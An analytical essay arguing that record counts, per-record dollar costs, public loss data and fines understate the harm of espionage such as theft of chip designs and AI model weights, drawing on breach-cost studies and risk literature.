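# Why counts of lost records and dollar costs understate the damage done by espionage

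## What a severity measure is for, and what espionage takes

Severity is how much harm one security incident does, as distinct from how often incidents happen. Insurers, companies and governments use severity figures to compare different kinds of incidents and decide which are worth paying to prevent. Most published figures originated with leaks of personal data. Analysts grade these leaks by the number of records exposed (a record is one person's or one account's entry in a stolen dataset) or by the cost to the victim in investigators' and lawyers' fees, fines and lost business. Espionage often exposes no personal data and leaves the victim with few or no such costs. Secretly copying an advanced AI model or a computer chip design can therefore score close to zero on both measures, whatever the copy is worth and whatever its new holder does with it.

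### Probability times severity

In NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), which the US standards agency wrote mainly for federal bodies, risk is typically a function of two things: the harm an event would do, and the likelihood that it happens. The traditional way to combine them is to multiply:

*expected yearly loss = probability of the incident in a year × severity*

For incidents that happen several times a year, the expected number of incidents takes the place of the probability.

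Suppose a company designs industrial sensors (the figures here are invented). Its employees lose laptops holding customer records about four times a year, and each loss costs $50,000 to clean up. Each year there is also a 2% chance that spies copy its whole design archive, which would do $500 million of harm. Lost laptops therefore cost an average of 4 × $50,000, or $200,000 a year, while espionage costs an average of 0.02 × $500 million, or $10 million a year, which is fifty times as much.

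Suppose the company's analysts estimate both frequencies correctly but put the cost of the espionage at $1 million, the bill for investigators and lawyers. Its expected cost drops to $20,000 a year, a tenth of the figure for laptops. A security system that costs $1 million a year and halves the chance of a successful theft would reduce the company's true expected losses by $5 million a year, but the analysts would calculate a reduction of only $10,000, so the company would reject it.

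Better data on how often spies break in would not help here, because the error is in the severity figure. If every severity figure were too low by the same factor, the company would spend too little on everything but would still rank its risks in the right order. The ranking goes wrong when the measure is about right for laptops but 500 times too low for espionage. *A taxonomy of cyber-harms* (Agrafiotis, Nurse and colleagues, 2018) notes that organisations try to set their security budgets in proportion to their risks, which works only if they can rank those risks accurately, and that poor knowledge of harm may lead them to install protections that cannot reduce it.

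Multiplying probability by severity is a crude method. A 2% chance of something nobody at the company has ever seen is a guess, and a firm that a $500 million loss would bankrupt has good reason to spend more than the average yearly loss would justify. But any more refined method still needs a severity figure.

### A theft that leaves the owner's copy in place

The owner of a stolen truck can see that it is gone and look up the price of a new one, but a company still has its product plans and customer lists after spies take them. James Lewis and Stewart Baker of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, make this point in a passage that appears in Intellectual Property Watch's *Report Challenges Assumptions on IP Valuation and Cybercrime* (2013): "Stolen information is not really gone." Economists call such a good non-rival, meaning one person's use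 of it leaves no less for anyone else.

When a spy copies a secret, the owner still has it, so nothing is missing to reveal the theft. Many victims of economic espionage do not learn of it until years after the loss, according to the Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive (2011), then the US government's coordinating body for counterintelligence. Some never learn of it. The owner also doesn't buy a replacement, so there is no purchase price to use as an estimate of the loss. And the owner cannot really get the secret back, because police who seize a thief's copy cannot know that it was the only one.

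Copying has also become very cheap. When investigators arrested Dongfan Chung, an engineer at Rockwell and Boeing who worked on the B-1 bomber and the space shuttle, he had 250,000 pages of sensitive documents in his house, enough to fill nearly four filing cabinets. The Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive calculated that, at two kilobytes a page, the documents would take up 488 megabytes and fit on a 75-cent CD. Prosecutors charged Chung with possessing the papers with intent to benefit China, but not with handing them over, so the public record does not settle how much China received, even though he was convicted and the number of pages is known.

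The owner loses exclusivity. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) describes a firm that no longer has a monopoly on its own findings and whose expected future revenue may fall as a result. The size of that loss depends on what someone else manages to do with the findings. Some stolen intellectual property cannot be turned into products, and by the reasoning in CSIS's *How Much Have the Chinese Actually Taken?*, the loss is then zero. In other cases, a theft of the same amount of data by the same route can reduce the victim's revenue for years and save the taker money on research.

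The largest loss from espionage is also among the hardest to measure. The Council of Economic Advisers charted the costs of a cyber incident by size and ease of measurement. Loss of intellectual property was among the largest and hardest to quantify, while forensic work and breach notices were among the smallest and easiest. The Council warned that counting only the immediately observable losses may drastically underestimate the total.

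### Victim's outlay, thief's gain, third-party loss

"How much did the theft cost?" has at least three answers. The victim's outlay is what the victim spends because of the incident. The thief's gain is what the stolen information is worth to whoever ends up with it, including the research they no longer have to pay for. The third-party loss falls on everyone else, such as the victim's country, its allies or the public. US criminal law already treats some of these amounts as separate, since courts can set fines by the loss, the gain or the value of the secret (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

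Research on ordinary cybercrime already uses separate accounts. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, a 2012 study by Anderson, Barton and colleagues prepared at the request of the UK Ministry of Defence, separates criminals' revenue, victims' direct losses, indirect losses and the cost of defence. It gives the example of a thief who strips lead from a church roof, earning a little cash and leaving a repair bill in the tens of thousands. Another example is a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010. The network earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on preventing spam. Even if only a third of that spending is attributed to the network, it is still more than 100 times what the owners earned.

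A loss to the victim can also be a net gain to society. Anderson and colleagues cite a Dutch government study of pirated entertainment, which found that consumers gained two dollars' worth of value for each dollar the music industry lost.

Espionage can produce both effects from one set of files. Take the sensor company again, and suppose that it eventually discovers the theft and pays its $1 million for investigators and lawyers. The figures, again invented, depend on who received the archive:

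| What the recipient does with the designs | Victim's outlay | Thief's gain | Third-party loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to build the sensor | $1 million | about zero | about zero |
| Sells a cheaper version to factories worldwide | $1 million | $80 million | −$300 million (buyers save money) |
| Fits the sensor to its army's missiles | $1 million | $80 million | $4 billion (the victim's country must rebuild its defences) |

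The outlay is the same in every row because investigators charge by the hour, and their rate does not depend on the missiles. The thief's gain is the same in the second and third rows, while the effect on third parties changes from a large benefit to a very large loss. The $500 million severity in the earlier example would have to be an average over outcomes like these.

The table deliberately leaves out the profit the company loses when a rival undercuts it. The company doesn't pay this money to anyone, so it is not an outlay, and the loss does not fall on third parties. It is part of what is best called the strategic loss, the lasting loss of competitive or national advantage, which includes both the victim's weakened position and the harm to other people.

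Whether the −$300 million should count in the theft's favour depends on whose welfare the analyst includes. A government that cares only about its own citizens would ignore savings made by factories abroad. CSIS's *Net Losses* (2014) presses a longer-run objection, that theft lowers the return on investing in new ideas and so slows their arrival. Today's buyers would then be saving money at the expense of later buyers.

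The missile row is invented, but the same CSIS study refers to press reports of a similar case, in which an intrusion into an American fighter aircraft programme added tens of millions of dollars in costs and caused delays while engineers rewrote or replaced software. According to the study, the monetary value of stolen military technology probably understates the full damage to the nation. The study also observes that thieves often gain less than their victims lose. A stolen bicycle, for example, may be a $500 loss to its owner and a $50 gain to the thief. When secrets are copied, the thief can gain more than the owner loses, because the owner still has the secrets.

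Which column matters depends on who is using it. Anderson and colleagues say a company may invest in protection until that stops reducing its own direct costs, while a government might also weigh the indirect losses. The outlay column could therefore be a tolerable guide to a firm's budget for lost laptops. For espionage, it is a poor guide for the firm, which also stands to lose future profit, and a much worse one for a government. The Council of Economic Advisers concluded that companies can rationally spend less on security than society would want, because they do not bear the harm that weak security does to others.

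The difficulty of finding the true cost does not justify a large estimate. In 2011 the defence contractor Detica put the cost of cybercrime to the UK at £27 billion a year and assigned £21 billion of it to companies, mostly for stolen business secrets and espionage. Anderson and colleagues could find no obvious foundation for the main espionage figures. They left industrial espionage out of their own estimates because they lacked reliable evidence. That was the honest choice, but adding up their table in effect counts those losses as zero. The Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive found that academic estimates of yearly losses from economic espionage ranged from $2 billion to $400 billion or more, and it called that range meaningless.

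### Model weights and chip designs

Two kinds of secret show the problem in an extreme form, since each packs years of expensive work into a modest set of files.

A chip design is the set of files a factory uses to make a processor. The files describe the processor's logic and the layout of transistors and wires that implements it. A large team needs several years to produce a leading design, but a thief can copy it in the time it takes to transfer the files. The thief then needs a factory that can make the chip. Very few factories can make the most advanced designs, so the same files may be worth a great deal to one government and little to another.

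Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model performs well, and whoever has the finished set can run the model. The US research organisation RAND (2024) made the best-known case for treating weights as the thing to protect in a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time). Sella Nevo and colleagues argued there that weights uniquely combine everything that is hard about building such a model. A developer, or a rival who wants to reproduce the weights, needs enormous computing power (thousands of processor-years for OpenAI's GPT-4), a huge body of training data and a stock of improvements to the training method. Reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

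A thief who already has a model's weights needs only its architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, is a much smaller secret that many employees know and that an attacker might infer from the weights. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or part of one. At that price a thief could generate more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, before spending the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. The weight files run to terabytes, which RAND saw as an opportunity for defenders because copying large files is easier to notice. Copying them is still fast, though, since two terabytes cross a one-gigabit-per-second connection in under five hours.

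The prices date from 2024 and are for models that are now old, but the argument rests on how many times more it costs to make the weights than to use them. The argument no longer applies once a developer has published a model's weights because, as RAND states explicitly, there is then no value in guarding particular copies. The severity of a theft therefore depends on who else already has the stolen weights, as well as on what they cost to make.

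The high cost of developing a model explains why someone would want to steal its weights, but it does not determine how much harm the theft does. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Rodriguez and Harris (2024) asked Nevo whether a stolen model loses its value as soon as a better one appears. Nevo distinguished two harms. In a competition between countries, better models do make a stolen one less valuable, though the theft might still put the attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Nevo was more worried about misuse. A thief who runs the model independently escapes the developer's monitoring and can train away its built-in refusals, and if the model can help someone do something terrible, it still can after a more capable successor appears a few months later. A criminal group that stole a model for this purpose would never have spent $78 million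 on training one, so the theft saves it nothing close to that sum, and the harm it could do has no fixed relation to the training cost.

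## Counting records: where the measure came from and what it predicts

### How a legal duty supplied the unit

Researchers count records largely because the law had already made companies count them. A California law that took effect in July 2003 required businesses to tell residents when an unauthorised person had acquired their unencrypted personal data. To do so, a company had to work out how many people were affected. Other states passed similar laws, many of which also require companies to report the number to a state official. By January 2015, 48 of the 50 states had a disclosure law, as Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2015) noted in *Hype and Heavy Tails*. The other two states have since passed one, and companies in the European Union have 72 hours to report a breach that puts people's privacy at risk.

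These duties apply only when personal data gets out. If a spy copies a company's chip designs and nothing else, the company has nobody to notify under these laws.

In the 2000s an online community began gathering breach reports from the news media and other websites. Freedom of information requests and new duties to disclose breaches helped, according to Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2016) in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*. Academic studies came to rely on two collections in particular, one from the volunteer-run Open Security Foundation and one from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a Californian nonprofit. Both listed who lost the data, when, and how many records were lost.

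Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, gave two reasons for measuring breaches by the number of identities stolen. The number shows how easily data leaks out of an organisation's systems, and it gives analysts a common unit for comparing, for example, a hospital's breach with a retailer's. Both reasons apply only if the thief was after personal data.

Commercial databases have since grown much larger, but they still depend on what becomes public. The *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), from the US research firm Cyentia Institute, draws on more than 150,000 incidents compiled from breach disclosures, company filings, lawsuits and freedom of information requests. A theft of designs can enter such a database through a lawsuit, but its entry will have no count of lost records. Cyentia attributes the early rise in reported incidents to large breaches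 and the spread of disclosure laws. It links a plateau that began in 2013 to attackers who worked slowly and discreetly, and to investigators who were busy with them instead of with ordinary criminals. Cyentia did not test this interpretation. If it is right, quieter intrusions were spreading while the data suggested that the problem had stopped growing.

### The distribution of breach sizes

Reported breaches range from a handful of records to billions. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that very large events are rare but far more common than they would be under a bell curve. One very large breach can multiply the average for a whole year, whereas one very tall person hardly changes the average height of a crowd.

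Maillart and Sornette analysed 956 breaches, mostly American, from 2000 to November 2008. Above about 70,000 records, the sizes followed what mathematicians call a power law:

*share of these breaches with at least V records = (70,000 / V)^0.7*

By this formula, about one in five of the large breaches reaches 700,000 records, one in 25 reaches 7 million and one in 125 reaches 70 million. A tenfold increase in size makes a breach only five times rarer, so the few largest breaches account for most of the stolen records. Because the exponent is below 1, the distribution has no finite average. No matter how many breaches an analyst collects, a larger one will eventually pull the average up again.

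The formula stopped fitting below 70,000 records because the data held too few small breaches. Maillart and Sornette rejected the explanation that hackers only went after big targets. The data was missing a huge number of thefts that nobody had reported. By one estimate, criminals had compromised 100 to 150 million home computers, and each of those was a possible small identity theft that the data did not include.

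Edwards and colleagues worked with the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's list, which held 4,486 breaches by February 2015. Only 2,234 of them had a record count, so the analysis left out the other half. The team tried more than 20 distributions on the breaches with counts and found that their sizes were log-normal, meaning the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve. A breach ten times the median size is therefore about as common as one a tenth of it. Log-normal distributions often arise when things grow by a percentage of their current size, as companies do. The team speculated that bigger companies hold proportionally more records and therefore lose more. But when they checked this on universities, they found no significant link between enrolment and breach size. The log-normal curve also fitted less well for breaches of more than a million records, which account for most of the records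 lost.

Because a few breaches are far larger than the rest, trends are hard to establish. The security company Symantec reported that the number of exposed records rose 493% from 2012 to 2013. Its total included a breach at Court Ventures, which early reports put at 200 million records and later ones at 3.1 million. Correcting that entry reduced the increase to 282%. Edwards and colleagues then simulated breach histories using a model with no upward trend, and increases of that size still appeared in about 15% of the year-to-year comparisons. They concluded that neither the size nor the frequency of breaches had grown over the decade.

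Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette combined two databases, included other countries and kept only breaches above 50,000 records. They found that these large breaches were getting larger. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019), a follow-up on US data, used a minimum of 10,000 records and found that breaches by outside hackers were growing in number and size. The different data and cut-offs may explain part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it, since Edwards and colleagues also saw no trend among breaches of 500,000 records or more.

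The largest breaches were hard to predict even for researchers who specialised in them. In 2016 Wheatley and colleagues estimated that the largest possible breach was about 200 million records and that this limit would grow by half within five years, though they warned that a breach at an internet giant could exceed it. The dataset in the 2019 paper includes a breach of 3 billion records.

Setting a minimum size makes sense because large breaches are harder to hide, so the data on them are more complete, and because they account for nearly all lost records. In the 2016 study, breaches above 50,000 records made up less than 10% of events but more than 99% of the records. The team also left out the almost 40% of events whose size was unknown. They reasoned that this would do no harm if those events were small, but would understate the risk if they were large. That is a reasonable gamble for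 personal data, but any minimum size also excludes espionage that exposes few or no personal records.

### From records to dollars

The best-known way to turn a count of lost records into a sum of money is to multiply it by a flat price per record. The Ponemon Institute, a US research firm, popularised this method in its yearly study of breach costs. It divided a year's total losses by the total records lost, which gave $188 per record in its 2013 report and $201 in its 2014 report. In 2014 the security analyst Jay Jacobs tested this method against Ponemon's data on 115 American breaches, in Data Driven Security's *Analyzing Ponemon Cost of Data Breach*. The flat price explained 13% of the variation in cost in the 2013 report's data and 2% in the 2014 report's. For comparison, Jacobs noted that a person's height explains about 25% of the variation in weight.

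His alternative was a curve:

*ln(cost) = 7.68 + 0.76 × ln(records)*

Here ln is the natural logarithm and cost is in dollars. Without logarithms, the formula is roughly *cost = $2,165 × records^0.76*. Since the exponent is below 1, cost rises more slowly than the number of records, and ten times as many records cost a little under six times as much. This makes sense because some costs barely depend on the size of the breach. Jack Freund, a specialist in measuring cyber risk, gives an example in ISACA's *Problems With Using Record Count as a Proxy for Risk*. A $100,000 fee for investigators works out at $100 a record for a breach of 1,000 records and ten cents a record for a breach of a million.

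Jacobs's curve explained 51% of the variation in the logarithm of cost, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 13% and 2%. In dollars, the curve was modestly more accurate than the flat price, missing the reported cost by $2.4 million on average instead of $2.7 million. The average breach in the data cost about $5.6 million. Jacobs concluded that many things besides the number of records determine the loss, and advised readers to take all the models "with a grain of salt".

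Researchers have nevertheless kept using the formula. Edwards and colleagues used it to forecast the national cost of breaches over three years and got $2.8 billion to $9.6 billion, where the flat price gave $5.4 billion to $55 billion. *Parametric insurance for extreme risks* (Lopez and Thomas, 2023) repeats the formula with the same coefficients and reports that it does badly on very large breaches. Farkas and colleagues had noticed this problem in an earlier paper and proposed new coefficients, 9.59 and 0.57. The table compares the methods.

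| Records | Flat price of $201 | Jacobs's formula | Farkas's coefficients | Ponemon's later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | $5 million | $4.8 million | $4.7 million | none |
| 1 million | $201 million | $79 million | $38 million | $39 million |
| 50 million | $10 billion | $1.5 billion | $358 million | $350 million |

The methods give similar estimates for 25,000 lost records, but at 50 million the flat-price estimate is 28 times the lowest of the others.

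The figures in the last column, which Lopez and Thomas present as what the breaches actually cost, are averages of simulations from IBM and Ponemon Institute's *2018 Cost of a Data Breach Study* (2018). The study had found only 11 companies with breaches of more than a million records, too few for its usual method, so it ran more than 150,000 random simulations based on those companies. Jacobs's predictions still lie far outside the simulated ranges, which run from $30 million to $49 million for a million records and from $263 million to $438 million for 50 million, but those ranges are themselves estimates. The new coefficients are also weaker evidence than they look, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can easily be made to pass close to two points. Lopez and Thomas call the adjustment very rough.

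Companies' actual costs have also been far lower than predicted. Target's 2013 breach involved the data of 70 million customers and had cost the retailer at least $291 million, according to eWeek's *RAND Insurance Payout Study Hints at Smaller Average Data Breaches*. Jacobs's formula gives about $2 billion. Another retailer, TJX, lost either 45 or 90 million records in a breach that became public in 2007. In NetDiligence's *The Truth in the Numbers* (2014), the risk analyst Patrick Florer recalls multiplying by $200 a record, getting $9.5 billion or $19 billion, and knowing that this could not be right. TJX spent perhaps $200 million. Jacobs's formula gives $1.4 billion to $2.4 billion, which is closer than the flat price but still at least seven times what TJX spent.

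Jacobs is not much to blame for this. The Ponemon breaches he used stopped at around 100,000 records, so anyone who applies his curve to 50 million records is going 500 times beyond the range of his data. Sasha Romanosky of RAND fitted a similar curve to a database that included much larger breaches and got an exponent of 0.3, which means that ten times as many records only double the cost. The exponent seems to depend heavily on which breaches are included, which is a reason to doubt any formula meant to cover all of them.

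A better flat price would not help either. The Cyentia Institute's *Exaggeration per record* used Ponemon's 2025 figure to estimate the loss from each incident in the size range the figure is supposed to cover. The estimates were wrong by 100% or more about 74% of the time, and by 1,000% or more about 37% of the time. Outside that range the results were worse. The institute's earlier report, *IRIS 20/20* (2020), put the total error from overestimated losses at $1.7 trillion and called the method "flat-out wrong". Cyentia still thinks record counts can help to estimate losses, provided the estimate is a range with probabilities attached.

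In *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events*, Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues (2022) examined 132,126 incidents from 2008 to 2020 and found no distinct pattern connecting the number of records with the size of the loss. Only 3.5% of the incidents had a loss figure. Their data also cover extortion and system failures, where there is little reason to expect the number of records to matter, and they compared averages for whole industries, which can hide a relationship that holds across individual breaches. Their result therefore doesn't contradict Jacobs's, but it suggests that any relationship is specific to leaks of personal data.

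### The case for counting anyway

A record count is often available long before the lawsuits finish and the final cost is known. That makes it attractive for parametric insurance, which pays according to an easily measured quantity without waiting for the loss to be assessed. A hurricane policy, for example, might pay according to wind speed. Lopez and Thomas suggest that record counts could be used the same way for data breaches, so that a company would get its money in time to help pay its investigators.

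Counts are also reasonably objective. Unlike a claim about lost reputation, a claim that a breach exposed 3.1 million records can, in principle, be checked by counting the records in the database. The Court Ventures figure fell by more than 98% because there was a fact to check it against.

In a 2019 paper, Wheatley and colleagues argue for counting records on the grounds that a count should not track cost too closely. They borrow the distinction insurers draw for natural disasters between damage (here, the number of records taken) and loss (the money it costs). If companies get better at cleaning up after breaches, the loss from each one falls even though thieves are taking as much data as ever. An analyst who watched only the dollars would think that security had improved. The quality of the clean-up doesn't affect the number of records taken, so that number gives a truer picture of how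 well companies protect data.

Each of these arguments is sound for personal data. If two thieves take the same kind of file from similar companies, the one who takes a million records usually does more harm than the one who takes a hundred, and more people need to be warned.

Even in the setting it was designed for, the measure is weakest on rare, enormous losses. Lopez and Thomas proved that when true losses have a heavier tail than the payments meant to match them, the average shortfall on large claims grows in proportion to the size of the loss. A strong correlation between payment and loss can reduce the shortfall but cannot stop it growing. An index can therefore look accurate across thousands of ordinary claims and still pay too little on the few that could ruin the policyholder.

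### What the thief can do with the data

A count treats every record as equal. This is misleading even for passwords, let alone trade secrets, because the danger depends on what each password can open. In 2025 researchers found an unsecured database of more than 16 billion logins and passwords. It held over 100 times as many records as the 2009 Heartland breach, in which criminals stole 130 million payment card numbers. But the Identity Theft Resource Center, a US nonprofit, judged in its *H1 2025 Data Breach Analysis* (2025) that the collection did not increase the risk to individuals, because the logins had already leaked in earlier breaches. The Center was more worried about companies, because attackers can use such a collection to get into important systems and then steal data or demand a ransom.

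With espionage, a record count can err in the opposite direction and understate the damage. In 2015 the US government disclosed that intruders had taken background-check files on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. That is about a sixth of Heartland's total, so a severity scale based on the number of people to notify would rank the card theft about six times higher. But a bank can cancel a stolen card number in minutes and issue another. The personnel files held people's answers to questions about their debts, drug use and foreign contacts, and a foreign intelligence service could use those answers for years to pick out officials to recruit or blackmail.

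That case at least involved people who could be counted. Florer's list of ways a breach can affect a company includes the theft of product designs that are then sold to a competitor, and a design doesn't correspond to any particular number of records. Counting files or gigabytes instead would not help, because two thefts of the same amount of data can do very different harm.

Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette began their 2016 paper with a description of cyber attacks that includes the theft of intellectual property and espionage by states, but they knowingly limited their analysis to personal data, a subset that they said appears minor beside other cyber risks. That limit was sensible for a study of privacy. An insurer or a government makes a mistake, however, when it treats a severity curve fitted to personal data as a curve for cyber incidents in general. Jacobs's formula gives no figure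 at all for stolen model weights, because it uses the logarithm of the number of records. Model weights contain no countable records, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

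## Counting dollars: response costs, fines and lost business

Dollar costs seem a better measure than lost records, because a company that loses its model weights may still pay investigators and lawyers and lose customers, and an analyst can add up those costs. The two best-known sources of dollar figures are the Ponemon Institute, which interviews people at organisations that have had a breach, and the Cyentia Institute, which studies losses that have become public. IBM sponsors, analyses and publishes Ponemon's research.

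### How IBM and Ponemon price a breach

Ponemon's method is activity-based costing. Researchers list the things an organisation does because of a breach and assign a cost to each. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) groups the costs under four headings:

| Heading | What it covers | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and escalation | Investigators, audits, crisis management, briefing executives and the board | $1.47 million |
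| Notification | Letters, emails and calls to the people affected, dealing with regulators | $0.39 million |
| Post-breach response | Help desks, credit monitoring, new payment cards, lawyers, discounts, fines | $1.20 million |
| Lost business | Downtime, departing customers, damage to reputation | $1.38 million |
| Total | | $4.44 million |

The first three headings consist largely of response costs, which are what a victim spends on investigation, notification, legal help and redress after finding a breach. Much of this spending is for people whose data leaked. In a quiet theft, the thief copies secrets without disrupting systems, exposing personal data or making a public demand, so the victim has no customers to notify and no cards to replace.

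IBM's report defines a breach broadly enough to include stolen trade secrets, but it limits costs to "known categories that apply to a broad set of business operations involving personal information". A company that loses a chip design can therefore count as a victim, but the report has no separate cost category for the main harm it suffers.

Lost business comes closest to measuring the damage from espionage, because it includes an estimate of the revenue a company will lose as customers leave, as well as bills it has already paid. But customers usually leave after a breach because they no longer trust the company with their data, or because its systems were down. The theft of a design gives them no reason to leave until a rival offers them a cheaper product based on it, and that can take years. The 2026 edition appeared in July 2026 and covers breaches from March 2025 onwards, so even the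 earliest victims had less than a year and a half to notice such a loss.

The figures are based on interviewees' estimates. For the 2025 edition, Ponemon conducted 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations. Interviewees marked costs on a number line instead of giving exact amounts, which protected confidentiality and persuaded more organisations to take part. They estimated indirect costs and missed opportunities separately. This is a reasonable way to get companies to discuss something embarrassing, but IBM acknowledges that some answers may be inaccurate or untruthful.

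IBM states that its sampling of organisations was not scientific, so nobody can calculate margins of error, and it believes the sample leans towards organisations with mature privacy or security programmes. IBM (2026) reports an average cost of $4.99 million across 602 organisations, 12% more than the year before, and emphasises attackers' use of AI. But the sample changes every year, so some of the increase could come from having interviewed different companies.

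The sample is especially unsuitable for measuring espionage because Ponemon leaves out very small and very large breaches. In 2025, the breaches it included ranged from 2,960 to 113,620 records. IBM's definition of a record includes information that reveals a company's proprietary data, but it doesn't specify whether a chip design counts as one record or 10,000. If it counts as one, the theft of that design would be too small to include in the study.

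The other problem is that the victims all know they were breached. In the 2025 edition, 19% of the breaches came to light because the attacker disclosed them, and 86% of the organisations suffered disruption to their operations. Spies try to avoid both disclosure and disruption. The cost of a breach also depends on when the victim finds it. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives averages of $4.32 million for breaches that companies found and contained within 200 days and $5.65 million for those that took longer. It would be wrong to extend that pattern to thefts that take ten years to find, let alone to those that are never found, where the victim spends nothing on a response.

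### $178 for an intellectual-property record

IBM put the cost of stolen intellectual property at $178 per record in 2025, the highest of any type of data, compared with $160 for customers' personal data. Thieves took or exposed intellectual property in 33% of the breaches IBM studied. In 2026 the share was 32%, and intellectual property was again the costliest type, according to FM magazine's *Data breach costs climb as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026).

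The $178 comes from the same four headings as every other cost in the report, so it doesn't include what a rival gains or what the victim loses to that rival years later. The gap of about 11% between it and the figure for customer data therefore doesn't show how much worse the theft of secrets is. The $178 also probably includes some of the cost of notifying customers whose data the thief took at the same time, because many breaches involve several types of data. The shares for the five types in the 2025 edition add up to 185%, so the average breach involved nearly two of them.

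The ranking also reverses in breaches involving "shadow AI" (AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval), where intellectual property cost $152 per record and customer data $166. Without margins of error, readers cannot tell whether either gap reflects a real difference.

The 32% doesn't measure espionage either, because ransomware gangs also steal secrets. These gangs lock a victim's systems or threaten to publish its files unless it pays. IBM found that 31% of ransomware attacks in the 2026 study used intellectual property to pressure the victim, and a gang has to reveal that kind of theft to profit from it.

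The AI figures have a similar gap. The 2025 edition sorts attacks on AI systems into five kinds: compromised suppliers, model inversion, model evasion, prompt injection and data poisoning. It has no category for copying the model itself. In model inversion, an attacker reconstructs private training data by studying a model's answers, and so obtains some of that data but not the weights. Model inversion was the most expensive kind of AI incident in 2026, with an average loss of $6.07 million, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). That figure would be a poor guide to the harm from stolen weights.

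### Losses on the public record

The Cyentia Institute avoids the problem of relying on interviews. The public loss records in its 2025 study come from Zywave, an insurance software company. Across incidents from 2015 to 2024, adjusted for inflation, the results were:

- a median loss of $603,000, so half of the recorded losses were smaller than this
- a mean loss of $14 million
- a 95th percentile of $32 million, so one loss in 20 was larger than this.

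The mean is 23 times the median because a few very large losses pull it up. IBM's average is lower than Cyentia's mean partly because Ponemon leaves out the largest breaches. It is higher than Cyentia's median partly because Cyentia's data include a growing number of small accidental leaks, which companies now have to disclose. Because the $603,000 median pools ten years of data, it doesn't show how the typical loss has changed over time. Cyentia estimates that the typical loss rose from $190,000 in 2008 to $2.9 million in 2024.

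For losses that end up in court or in a company's accounts, this is better evidence than a mark on a number line, but it is weak for losses that never get there. Cyentia warns that its figures mostly reflect easily quantified direct losses, such as response costs and lost revenue, and often miss indirect and intangible ones. It therefore calls its estimates conservative.

When a design is stolen, the recorded loss may leave out nearly all of the harm. If the public record showed only the $1 million that the sensor company paid for investigators and lawyers, the recorded loss would be 0.2% of the $500 million in harm. A $1 million loss would also look ordinary among Cyentia's figures, so an analyst would have no reason to suspect that something was missing.

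Many thefts will have no entry in Cyentia's data. Cyentia says the data underrepresent incidents that have no immediate visible effect or that companies have no legal duty to disclose. To look for gaps, it compared its data with attacks picked up in 2024 by Feedly, which monitors news and threat reports. Feedly found more than 3,500 incidents in the last quarter of the year, enough to show that an apparent drop in Cyentia's data was only a delay in reporting. The comparison is a good check for late reports, but news monitoring can't pick up thefts that nobody has noticed.

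### Why the largest intrusions seem to cost less

The largest losses from system intrusions have fallen sharply in Cyentia's data, which looks like good news about espionage. A system intrusion is any unauthorised access to a computer system or network, and most espionage by hackers would count as one. In 2008, one in ten recorded losses from intrusions was above about $221 million. By 2024 that threshold had fallen by 97%, to $7.4 million, although the median loss had doubled to $1.3 million. Cyentia finds the drop "both dramatic and curious" and concludes that the biggest intrusions are now much less expensive.

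That is true of the recorded costs, but only some of the possible reasons for it mean that intruders are doing less harm.

Better protection of payment cards is one possible explanation. Retailers' losses fell almost as steeply, from $147 million to $6 million at the same percentile, and Cyentia suspects that industry security rules and chip cards limited the amount of data thieves could take. The Heartland card theft happened near the start of this period. If thefts like that accounted for most of the largest intrusion losses, the harm from them really has fallen.

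Some of the change may also come from how Cyentia classifies incidents. It counts ransomware separately, and some criminals who would once have only stolen data now demand a ransom as well. At the same percentile, ransomware losses rose from $5 million to $27.6 million. Classification can't explain all of the change, since $27.6 million is still far below $221 million.

The delay caused by lawsuits probably explains less. Lawsuits take years, so the public record of recent losses is incomplete, but this is also true for ransomware, where recorded losses rose.

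The starting figure, for 2008, is uncertain because a few very expensive cases could have had a large effect on it. Cyentia normally reports the 95th percentile, but used the 90th for its trends because in some periods it had too few large losses to estimate the 95th reliably.

The remaining possibility is that the harm has become less visible. If an intruder who once stole card numbers now steals product designs, the victim would pay investigators instead of facing lawsuits from banks and customers. The recorded loss would shrink whether or not the actual loss did. Cyentia's published trends do not separate intrusions by what the intruder stole, so they cannot show how often this happened.

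Card security seems the most likely main cause, because it would also explain the similar fall among retailers, whose trade secrets are not an obvious target for spies. If so, the $221 million was mostly the cost of stolen cards and espionage contributed little to it, so its disappearance is not evidence that espionage has become less harmful.

### Fines follow duties to other people

Fines might seem like an independent judgement of severity, since a regulator or court sets them. In IBM's 2025 study, 32% of breaches led to a fine, and nearly half of those fines were above $100,000.

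Regulators fine companies for failing in a duty to others, such as protecting patients' records or telling customers about a leak. A company generally has no such duty to protect its own chip designs. If spies copy them, the company is the injured party, and regulators usually have nothing to fine it for.

Espionage occasionally leads to penalties for the victim. A manufacturer that loses a customer's design may owe that customer a contractual penalty, and a company listed on a stock exchange can be penalized for what it tells investors. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined the technology company Unisys $4 million for misleading investors about intrusions connected with SolarWinds, a Russian espionage campaign. Unisys would have avoided this fine if it had described the intrusions accurately, but the spies would still have had the same information.

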